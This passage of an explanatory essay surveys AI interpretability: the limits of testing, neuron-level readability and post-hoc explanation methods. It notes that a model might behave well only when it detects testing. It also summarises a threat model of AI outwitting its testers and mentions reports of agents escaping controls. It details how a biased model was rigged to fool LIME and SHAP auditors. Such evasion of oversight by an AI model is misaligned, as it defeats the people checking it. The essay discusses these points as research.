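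In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not due only to overfitting.

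Durán thinks a person's face doesn't justify believing that they are a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which photographs of faces don't record. He therefore also asks whether a system's concepts fit with established knowledge, and whether other people have debated the system and replicated its results.

These requirements make the theory more convincing, but they bring back some of the need for understanding. To judge whether a system's concepts are sound, somebody has to know what they are. That was easy for Wu and Zhang's network, which had only two categories, both chosen by people, but it is harder for a language model that has formed millions of features in training.

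### How much a clean test record shows

Critics of this reliance on testing reply that tests cover only the situations somebody has tried. Durán's example of IBM's Watson for Oncology supports them. The system recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, although IBM exaggerated what it could do. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Durán concludes that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another.

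Durán and Formanek accept John Symons and Jack Horner's argument that people cannot test every path through a piece of software in any human timescale. A program with only 60 independent yes-or-no choices has 2^60 paths, more than a billion billion. At a million tests a second, checking them all would take about 36,500 years.

Testers can instead use a random sample of cases. If a system fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n random tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails on one case in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so a system that passes them all probably has a lower failure rate than one in 1,000. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, testers need about three million tests without a failure. Even at that rate, a chatbot would fail about 500 times a week if 500 million people each asked it one question a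 week.

This calculation assumes the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use. That assumption can fail if the system is used in a hospital in another country, or if it behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. More tests of the same sort won't help with either problem.

Comparing different models can reveal some inputs for which the training examples did not determine the answer. For instance, the counting network and the difference network give different answers when both inputs are 0.5. But a tester would have to think of trying 0.5 to discover this.

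Durán replies that a judgement of reliability is always provisional, and that people should stop calling a system reliable if it keeps failing. This policy is reasonable when people can notice the early failures and tolerate their consequences.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Another argument that creators need not understand their models is that people understand little about one another. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that the reasons judges and loan officers give for their decisions may not describe what went on in their minds. They quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven one. A loan officer swayed by an applicant's clothes may sincerely give another reason.

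In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said it was unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues consider this a double standard. They fear this requirement would keep accurate tools out of fields such as law and medicine, where human experts can't meet the same demand.

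Zerilli and colleagues do support a right to an explanation, but they want it to be the kind people give each other. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they distinguish explanations in terms of physics, of how a mechanism is designed, and of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, one could in principle explain this by describing the state of billions of her neurons, but her friends would learn more from hearing that she wants to save money for a house. They think an explanation of an automated decision should also be short and name the few factors that mattered most.

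Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that even if machines are as transparent as people, what remains hidden may be more dangerous in machines. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so people have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems develop quickly, from different data and with different goals. Hill's extreme example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips to fulfil its instructions, which no human official would do. He also worries that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

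Hidden prejudice in judges and employers does a lot of harm, so Hill may be too generous when he calls the hidden part of people's thinking "safe". But that harm is familiar, and investigators know to look for it. The mentions of goblins that spread through OpenAI's models were harmless, but experience with human writers would not have led anyone to test for them.

The double-standard argument is also mainly about the explanation principle. It may be enough to tell a refused applicant which factors counted most, but creators who have to repair a faulty model may need to know how its mechanism works.

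### Challenging an output without knowing its cause

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency*, suggests that when nobody can explain how a system reached its decision, people should at least be able to contest it. A defendant can argue that a risk score is wrong, for example by presenting evidence that contradicts it, without knowing how the system calculated the score.

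Walmsley describes several ways to make this possible. A judge can treat the score as one piece of evidence and weigh it against what the defendant says. Developers can ask users during development whether the system seems accurate and fair. They can also use successful challenges as error signals in further training, much as Spotify adjusts its recommendations when a listener dislikes a song.

He recognises problems with each of these. Human review is slow and can introduce the reviewer's own biases. Defendants, unlike Spotify's listeners, have an obvious reason to say that the system is wrong, so he suggests other signals, such as how often parole boards overrule it or whether borrowers repay loans despite a bad prediction. But the second signal is available only for people who got a loan, so nobody finds out when the system refuses someone who would have repaid.

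People also have to use their right to object. Hardly any of UnitedHealth's elderly patients appealed, although most appeals reportedly succeeded. A person who doesn't know the grounds for a decision may not realise it is worth challenging. Walmsley notes that unfair treatment of a whole group can show up in statistics, whereas a single unfair decision is harder to prove because someone can usually find a plausible defence of it. Contestability can therefore correct some mistakes without anyone understanding the model, but it leaves much of the work to the people harmed by those mistakes.

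### Opposite conclusions from the same ignorance

People who agree that creators don't understand large models can still disagree about what to do. AI Frontiers recommends studying models at a higher level, as meteorologists study the weather without tracking every molecule. It favours *representation engineering*, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons that are associated with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Researchers have used this to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. AI Frontiers concludes that creators can make models safer without a mechanistic account of how they work.

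The essay comes from people who work on representation engineering, so they are not neutral judges of it. Their method requires looking inside the model, and the patterns it uses are fairly similar to the directions that sparse autoencoders find. They reject the goal of explaining a model neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit, but they still want creators to know something about its internal workings.

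Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), draw the opposite conclusion. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the book's website, compares today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant. Yudkowsky and Soares think research on neural networks has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they say they did not calculate this figure.

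They do admire some of the research. A team at the research lab Transluce studied why a small language model said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The team found strong activations associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. Suppressing these activations led the model to give the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program written by hand.

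Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody should build AI much more capable than people while creators understand so little about how it works. If creators can't understand a model's internal workings, they can't be sure what aims it acquired in training. A very capable model could pursue those aims with strategies its creators never considered. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a failure to kill everyone, so nobody would be left to learn from it.

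This argument depends on researchers' ignorance, on how such a system would behave, and on whether people could recover from its first serious failure. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how little researchers understand, but expect failures to be small at first and so prefer careful testing. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't say that understanding is impossible. They would still like a foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, but they doubt that the field can catch up at its current pace.

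The researchers who ran the beta-carotene trial could stop it when they saw the treatment was doing harm. People who want to rely on testing assume that the creators of AI will be able to do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares think the creators will lose this ability once a system can outwit the people testing it.

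## Whether the parts of a trained network have readable meanings

A trained network is easier to understand if most of its neurons have one job that a person can name, because researchers can then study the network directly. If most neurons mix unrelated jobs, researchers must first find another way to divide the network up. For several years, most interpretability researchers thought neurons mixed unrelated jobs. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to convince them, wrote that they had misread the evidence. By early December, several groups had published tests that bear on his claim.

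### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the neurons' activity into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person then scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 for how easy they were to interpret, without knowing which were which. The features scored much higher than the neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't come up with any hypothesis about what it did.

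The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older model. The researchers tested each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more features than neurons, so its features share neurons. On this view, the things that activate a neuron may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together, so studying the neuron by itself is close to useless.

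Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, don't prove superposition. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes this point from a glossary by Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that learned modular addition. Suppose two neurons store two features, A as (0.71, 0.71) and B as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons look polysemantic because each responds to both features. But there is no superposition, because there are only two features for two neurons and they are at right angles. The sum of the two activations depends only on A, and the first activation minus the second depends only on B.

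A neuron could therefore be confusing because the network has more features than neurons, because its features don't line up with individual neurons, or because researchers haven't noticed what the neuron's inputs have in common. Cammarata now thinks the last explanation covers most cases.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata went back to this neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape found in both. Showing the network V shapes on other objects can test this, because a V-shape detector should respond to them and a neuron that had stored two unrelated concepts should not.

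In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata also withdraws the example he and Chris Olah had used to introduce superposition. In 2019 they found a part of InceptionV1 that seemed to detect cars and then spread this information over neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" in the dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it. But no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

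He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He blames faults in the network's architecture, and thinks their weak tools made the problem look worse. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements that engineers have since adopted, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He has put the retrained network online for others to browse.

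Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. If superposition were at work, the smaller networks should instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

This seems to conflict with the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, whose small networks learned to overlap their features. But the researchers had made up features that were unrelated to one another, so there was no sensible way to merge them. In their main experiments, the numbers that stored the features also didn't pass through a fixed function, whereas the activations of neurons do. Both sets of results could be right if networks overlap features in some places and not in others.

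The retrained network is good evidence that the confusion in InceptionV1 was avoidable, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than the contents of photographs.

### How a neuron branches out

Cammarata argues that most of the neurons that still look polysemantic result from what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one job and adds related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". The phrase doesn't contain "iy", so a person who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs, while someone who had watched it develop would see the connection.

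If he is right, a neuron's contents are informative even when varied, because each leads to the next. Under superposition, the network could have grouped its features in many other ways that worked almost as well.

A clever person can find a link between almost any two things after the fact. "Cats and cars share a V shape" and "'diy' contains 'iy'" are convincing because they are specific, and the second also because training records show the order of events. A looser link, such as "both are things people own", would explain very little. So descriptions need to be tested on whether they predict something their writer hasn't seen.

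### What "90% of neuron poles" means

Cammarata's most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A *neuron pole* is one of the two signs, positive or negative, that a neuron's activation can take. In the small networks that compute "exclusive or", activations are never negative. But in most current language models, each neuron computes two sums from its inputs, often called the gate (g) and the up value (u), and combines them like this:

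activation = u × g / (1 + e^−g)

When the gate is strongly positive, the activation is close to u × g. When the gate is strongly negative, the activation is close to zero:

| Gate | Up value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

The neuron multiplies its output direction, a fixed list of numbers, by its activation and adds the result to the *residual stream*, the running state that every layer reads and adds to. An activation of 5.7 adds a large multiple of that direction, and one of −5.7 subtracts the same amount, so positive and negative activations can serve different functions.

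This means a neuron can have two unrelated jobs while each of its poles counts as having one. Counting by poles is still a reasonable way to compare with the 2023 results, because the neurons in those models had almost no negative activity. But the comparison is only loose because the models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" have all changed since then.

Cammarata acknowledges how much the percentages depend on judgement. Researchers have to decide how weak an activation must be before they ignore it, since weak activations tend to bring in more distant topics. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. Researchers also have to decide whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two.

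His tools sometimes make neurons look less interpretable than they are. One tool listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, although the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, at least when strongly active. He says he included an overall number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

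He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights. But these are estimates by a researcher at Goodfire, the company arguing for neurons. A group that posts as inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

On 10 November Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, with Cammarata as one of the authors. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a component called a router sends each token to only a few of many blocks of neurons, called "experts".

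They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they kept the most strongly active neurons in the chosen experts and set the remaining 92.2% to zero. The model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, this rise would lower the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of the weak activations that make a neuron look confusing therefore have little effect on the output.

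Next, the researchers traced which earlier parts of the model activated each neuron on different occasions and which later parts used its output. They then grouped similar occasions into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The words share an ending but not a meaning, so whether the neuron has one job or two depends on whether one goes by spelling or by meaning. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

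They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Another AI model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. It also predicted the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers switched off the neuron, which worsened the predictions of the model containing it, and then put the predicted activations in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement would have repaired. AI models also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

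The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A description that said "American states" might do nearly as well as "Colorado", since most random passages mention neither. Also, when a neuron is rarely active, most of the passages the judge picks out could be wrong. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time, both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but would also pick out 4,995 that don't.

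Predicting how strongly a neuron activates is a harder test than predicting whether it activates. In the "exclusive or" network that counts its inputs, neuron h1 has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible pairs of inputs. Someone who described it as "at least one input is on" would always be right about whether it was active. But replacing its activation with 1 whenever an input was on would make the network output −1 instead of 0 when both were on. The 73% result is better evidence that Goodfire's descriptions capture what the neurons do, although it covers only strong activations and leaves more than a quarter of the repairable damage unrepaired.

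### What neurons add to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work focused on what makes a neuron active. Anthropic published the study on 23 November.

One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, though someone who looked only at the prompts might call the neuron polysemantic. An automated description based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". The neuron also shows why it matters whether an activation is positive or negative, because it promotes "John" only when its activation is negative.

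Shone and Dunlap sampled many cases and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of them or fewer. This result is narrower than the claim that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could add one concept on one occasion and an unrelated one on another. It is still evidence against the idea that neurons routinely add a mix of unrelated concepts that only later layers can separate.

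Shone and Dunlap also tested two other common objections to studying neurons. One is that a concept's representation seems to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The other objection, that models spread facts over many neurons, is partly right. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could read how the model recalls it, though that would take more work than finding a single neuron that stores it.

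### Larger models need more neurons for each token

Goodfire's result about weak activations came from only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were *dense*, meaning that every token goes through all the neurons. inneratom-ai allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

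Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other dense families also needed more neurons as they grew:

| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
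|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading 286,000 descriptions at ten seconds each would take 33 days without a break, and they would cover only one token. Even if every description were perfect, nobody could follow the whole computation by reading them.

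This doesn't contradict Cammarata's main claim, despite the post's title, because a model can need many neurons that each have a clear job. The number needed also grows much more slowly than the model, since the largest Gemma has 100 times as many weights as the smallest. The test is slightly stricter for large models because they start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. A researcher with a specific question may need only a small fraction of the active neurons.

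The group criticizes Goodfire's own figure more directly. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but removed none from a "shared" expert that processes every token. Counting those neurons too, inneratom-ai found that the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons. If one ranks all these neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

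Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens. If an expert receives only computer code, its neurons will seem to specialise in code. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple statistical method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet tried this on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

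### Overlap in the residual stream

The main claim of *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) is that well-trained models working near their full capacity have something like superposition in the residual stream that connects the neurons, but not in the neurons themselves.

One reason is that the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons in all, but its residual stream is a list of only 4,096 numbers, so the neurons' output directions can't all be at right angles to one another.

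Another reason is noise. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by about 1/64, since 64 is the square root of 4,096. If a model adds n such directions at equal strength, their combined interference with any other direction is typically about √n/64. This is a tolerable 0.16 for 100 directions, but for 4,096 directions it is 1, as large as the signal itself. Trained directions needn't be random, so a real model may do better. But Linsefors argues that overlap in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it.

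Linsefors also cites a result from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a network's weights into separate components. VPD yielded fewer active components in the layers of neurons than there are neurons. If the neurons held more features than their number, one would expect more components than neurons. This argument depends on the method, which could have missed some components.

Overlapping directions in the residual stream can mislead researchers even if every neuron has a clear meaning. To see how one neuron influences another, researchers can multiply the first neuron's output direction by the second neuron's input weights. Suppose the first neuron's output represents Hebrew text and the second neuron detects nutrition labels. Their directions may overlap slightly just because the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep every direction separate, so the weights will show a connection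 between them. That connection has no effect if the two neurons are never active on the same text.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections *interference weights* if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had seen hints of them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens. To study them in a simpler setting, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored its connections by how much they affected the output and whether they helped. They hope researchers can eventually identify the useless connections, remove them and read what remains like a computer program.

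In August 2026, Turner and colleagues still assumed that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they contribute to different features in different contexts. Cammarata's essay came out two months later. If he is right, researchers may not need a list of learned features before they study a model's connections, but they would still have to work out which connections are real.

### Doubts about learned features

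The argument for neurons also depends on how good the alternative is. A sparse autoencoder's features are usually easier to label than neurons were in 2023, but the experiment on GPT-4 showed that they leave out much of what a model relies on.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers insert one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate is for one autoencoder in one layer, and tracing a circuit takes several. He thinks many people missed this because researchers reported the rise in loss on an ordinary linear scale. As models improve, each further reduction in loss takes more computing power, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. For the same reason, Goodfire's 2.9%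 may represent more lost ability than it seems to.

Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, mostly agreed with Bushnaq but wanted researchers to also judge autoencoders by how well people can explain their features. Nanda also agreed, though he found the conversion into computing power hard to do properly. He guessed that autoencoders could still be useful tools.

Researchers found another problem when they trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, yet its features often score about as well as a trained model's on the usual summary measures. The text may already contain overlapping patterns that even a random network passes on, or random networks may create such patterns. A high average score therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found how a model works and not just regularities in the text, though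 some features from trained models clearly do reflect learned computation.

Cammarata found that sparse autoencoders mostly rediscovered existing neurons, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). If so, researchers could have read most of the same features from the original network without the great expense of training a second one.

Researchers outside Goodfire had already found evidence for neurons in a different way. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. The work first appeared in November 2025, almost a year before Cammarata's essay.

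Studies of image networks suggest the opposite. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, a network from 2012, with *principal components*, the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in activations. The most important components described the network's activity more completely than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret. In another project's three online experiments on ResNet50 and VGG16, two networks from the mid-2010s, 481 participants recognised common visual patterns more reliably for learned features than for neurons.

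Cammarata, who blames old architectures for much of the confusion, could reply that these networks are old. That reply would be consistent with his results on InceptionV1. But these studies measured what ordinary people could recognise, which is a useful check on specialists who have spent months looking at neurons.

### What each side means by "understand"

Cammarata's 26,000-word essay drew a lot of attention. It followed a summer of reports that groups of AI agents built by leading companies had escaped their controls and caused disruption online, often without the companies noticing. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed buying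 or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Other specialists were much less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

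Potts's first complaint was fairer in October than it is now, because the November studies contain measurements. Arora and colleagues had published some even earlier, which may be part of why the essay changed so little for people who already followed the field.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Cammarata counts a neuron as understood when a person can say why the things it responds to belong together. Tigges and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a description must let someone predict when the neuron will be active and how strongly. Hilton's figure covers a model's inner workings as a whole, including how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons and roughly 100 billion pairs in which one neuron could influence another in a later layer, so someone could describe nearly all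 the neurons and still have checked almost none of the pairs.

In Creel's terms, readable neurons would give creators only part of structural transparency, and they would still lack functional transparency. Cammarata acknowledges that the findings he reports are not a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

Readable neurons would still help in practice. As one reader replied to Africa, researchers could trace circuits in the original model without first training transcoders to stand in for its neurons. That would remove a concern about Anthropic's 2025 graphs, which is that the stand-in may work differently from the model.

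Knowing what each neuron means isn't enough to tell what a network computes, as the "exclusive or" network shows. Its two neurons have simple names, "how many inputs are on" and "both inputs are on", but the network's output also depends on the multiplier of −2 on the second neuron. If one changes the multiplier to −1, both neurons behave as before and keep their names, but the network outputs 1 whenever at least one input is on.

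## Whether explanations of single outputs are true of the system

When a bank refuses someone a loan, they want to know why, and clear names for all the network's neurons would not by themselves explain the refusal. To explain a single output, creators mostly use *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces after the model has answered. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what caused the output. It can be plausible without being faithful, for instance if it lists factors that a sensible loan officer would have considered but the model ignored.

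### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME is among the most popular methods and needs no access to the weights. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe how it works before they attack it. The program makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. It looks for the formula with the lowest value of:

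sum over all copies of closeness × (model's output − formula's output)² + penalty for complexity

Copies closer to the original count for more, and the penalty keeps the number of inputs in the formula small. The multipliers in the finished formula are the explanation.

Suppose a credit score rises by one point for each $1,000 of income up to $50,000 and then stays flat. For an applicant who earns $45,000, copies with incomes within $4,000 of that give a multiplier of 1 point per $1,000. Copies at $25,000, $45,000 and $65,000 have scores of 25, 45 and 50, and the best straight line through them rises by only 0.625 points per $1,000. An applicant who used these two numbers to guess the effect of a $10,000 raise would get 10 points and about 6, but the model would add 5. Mittelstadt writes that a local approximation is accurate only for a "slice" of the model, and that the people who make the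 approximation have to trade off its simplicity and insight against the size of that slice.

### Sharing out a loan score

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and SHAP is the usual software for the calculation. Suppose a loan model gives an applicant a score of 10 with no inputs known, 30 with only income known, 20 with only debt known, and 60 with both. (Debt raises the score because this applicant has little of it.) The method reveals the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one adds:

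| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Debt first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Income alone adds 20 points and debt alone adds 10. The other 20 points appear only when the model has both, and the method splits them equally, so income gets a credit of 30 and debt a credit of 20. Together the credits equal the whole difference between 60 and 10. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so programs usually work from a sample of the combinations.

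A model can't normally run with an input missing, so the program fills the gap from a *baseline*, such as the values of a typical applicant. If the lender uses a typical approved applicant instead, the score might be 70 with no inputs known, 50 with income and 90 with debt. It is still 60 with both:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 50 − 70 = −20 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
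| Debt first | 60 − 90 = −30 | 90 − 70 = 20 |
| Average | −25 | 15 |

The model and the applicant are the same as before, but income's credit has gone from 30 to −25. Both results can be right, because the applicant earns more than most people who apply and less than most people who succeed. A reader who sees the credits without the baseline can't tell which group the applicant is being compared with.

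### Asking what would have changed the output

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. Mittelstadt says it points to a "close possible world" in which the person gets the result they wanted. If the pass mark is 65, the lender could tell this applicant, "With the income of a typical approved applicant, you would have scored 90 and got the loan."

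The lender can check this statement by running the model once on the changed input, so it is hard to get wrong by accident. But a smaller rise in income or a lower debt might also have been enough, and the lender chooses which of these true statements to make. None of them shows how the model combines income and debt.

### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

For images, the usual explanation is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. People tend to trust a map that outlines the bird in a photograph of a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all.

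The researchers took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change no matter how many layers they randomised. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

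In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had recognised it. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to an explanation of medical scans that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random.

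Some methods multiply each pixel's value by the slope of the output with respect to that pixel. In a picture of a digit, the background pixels are zero, so they score zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape shows up in the map. With these methods, and a related one called Integrated Gradients, the bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, changed almost immediately, a change that a person looking only at the picture would probably have missed.

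Two saliency methods that passed both tests are plain gradients, which show how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, and GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network to locate important regions. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts these as the only two that fully passed. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) described other maps that passed the weight test. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, so the map could still highlight the wrong pixels.

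### Hiding a biased model from its auditors

Slack and colleagues asked whether a dishonest company could get an innocent-looking explanation for a discriminatory model. Using records of 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data, they built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone. LIME and SHAP both explain a model's outputs by running it on altered inputs, which often don't resemble any real person's record. The researchers therefore trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones. The finished system used race for real records, but for altered ones it used a meaningless input that the researchers had added to the data and that was uncorrelated with race.

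LIME then ranked the meaningless input first for every defendant in the test set. In one case, the multiplier for race went from −0.42 to 0 and the one for the meaningless input went from 0 to 0.42. The attack worked less well on SHAP, pushing race out of first place for 84% of defendants with one meaningless input and 67% with two. The system built to fool SHAP also matched the original racist model on only 91% of real cases, while the one built to fool LIME matched it on all of them.

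This is a danger mainly for outsiders, since the company's own engineers would know about the detector. An auditor with a list of real decisions could also discover this model's bias without any explanation method, because every black defendant got one prediction and everyone else got the other. But the trick works because both methods rely on how a model treats inputs that never occur in practice. A model without a detector has not been trained to handle such inputs sensibly, so its explanations may also partly describe behaviour that never affects a real person.

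### Methods that disagree with each other

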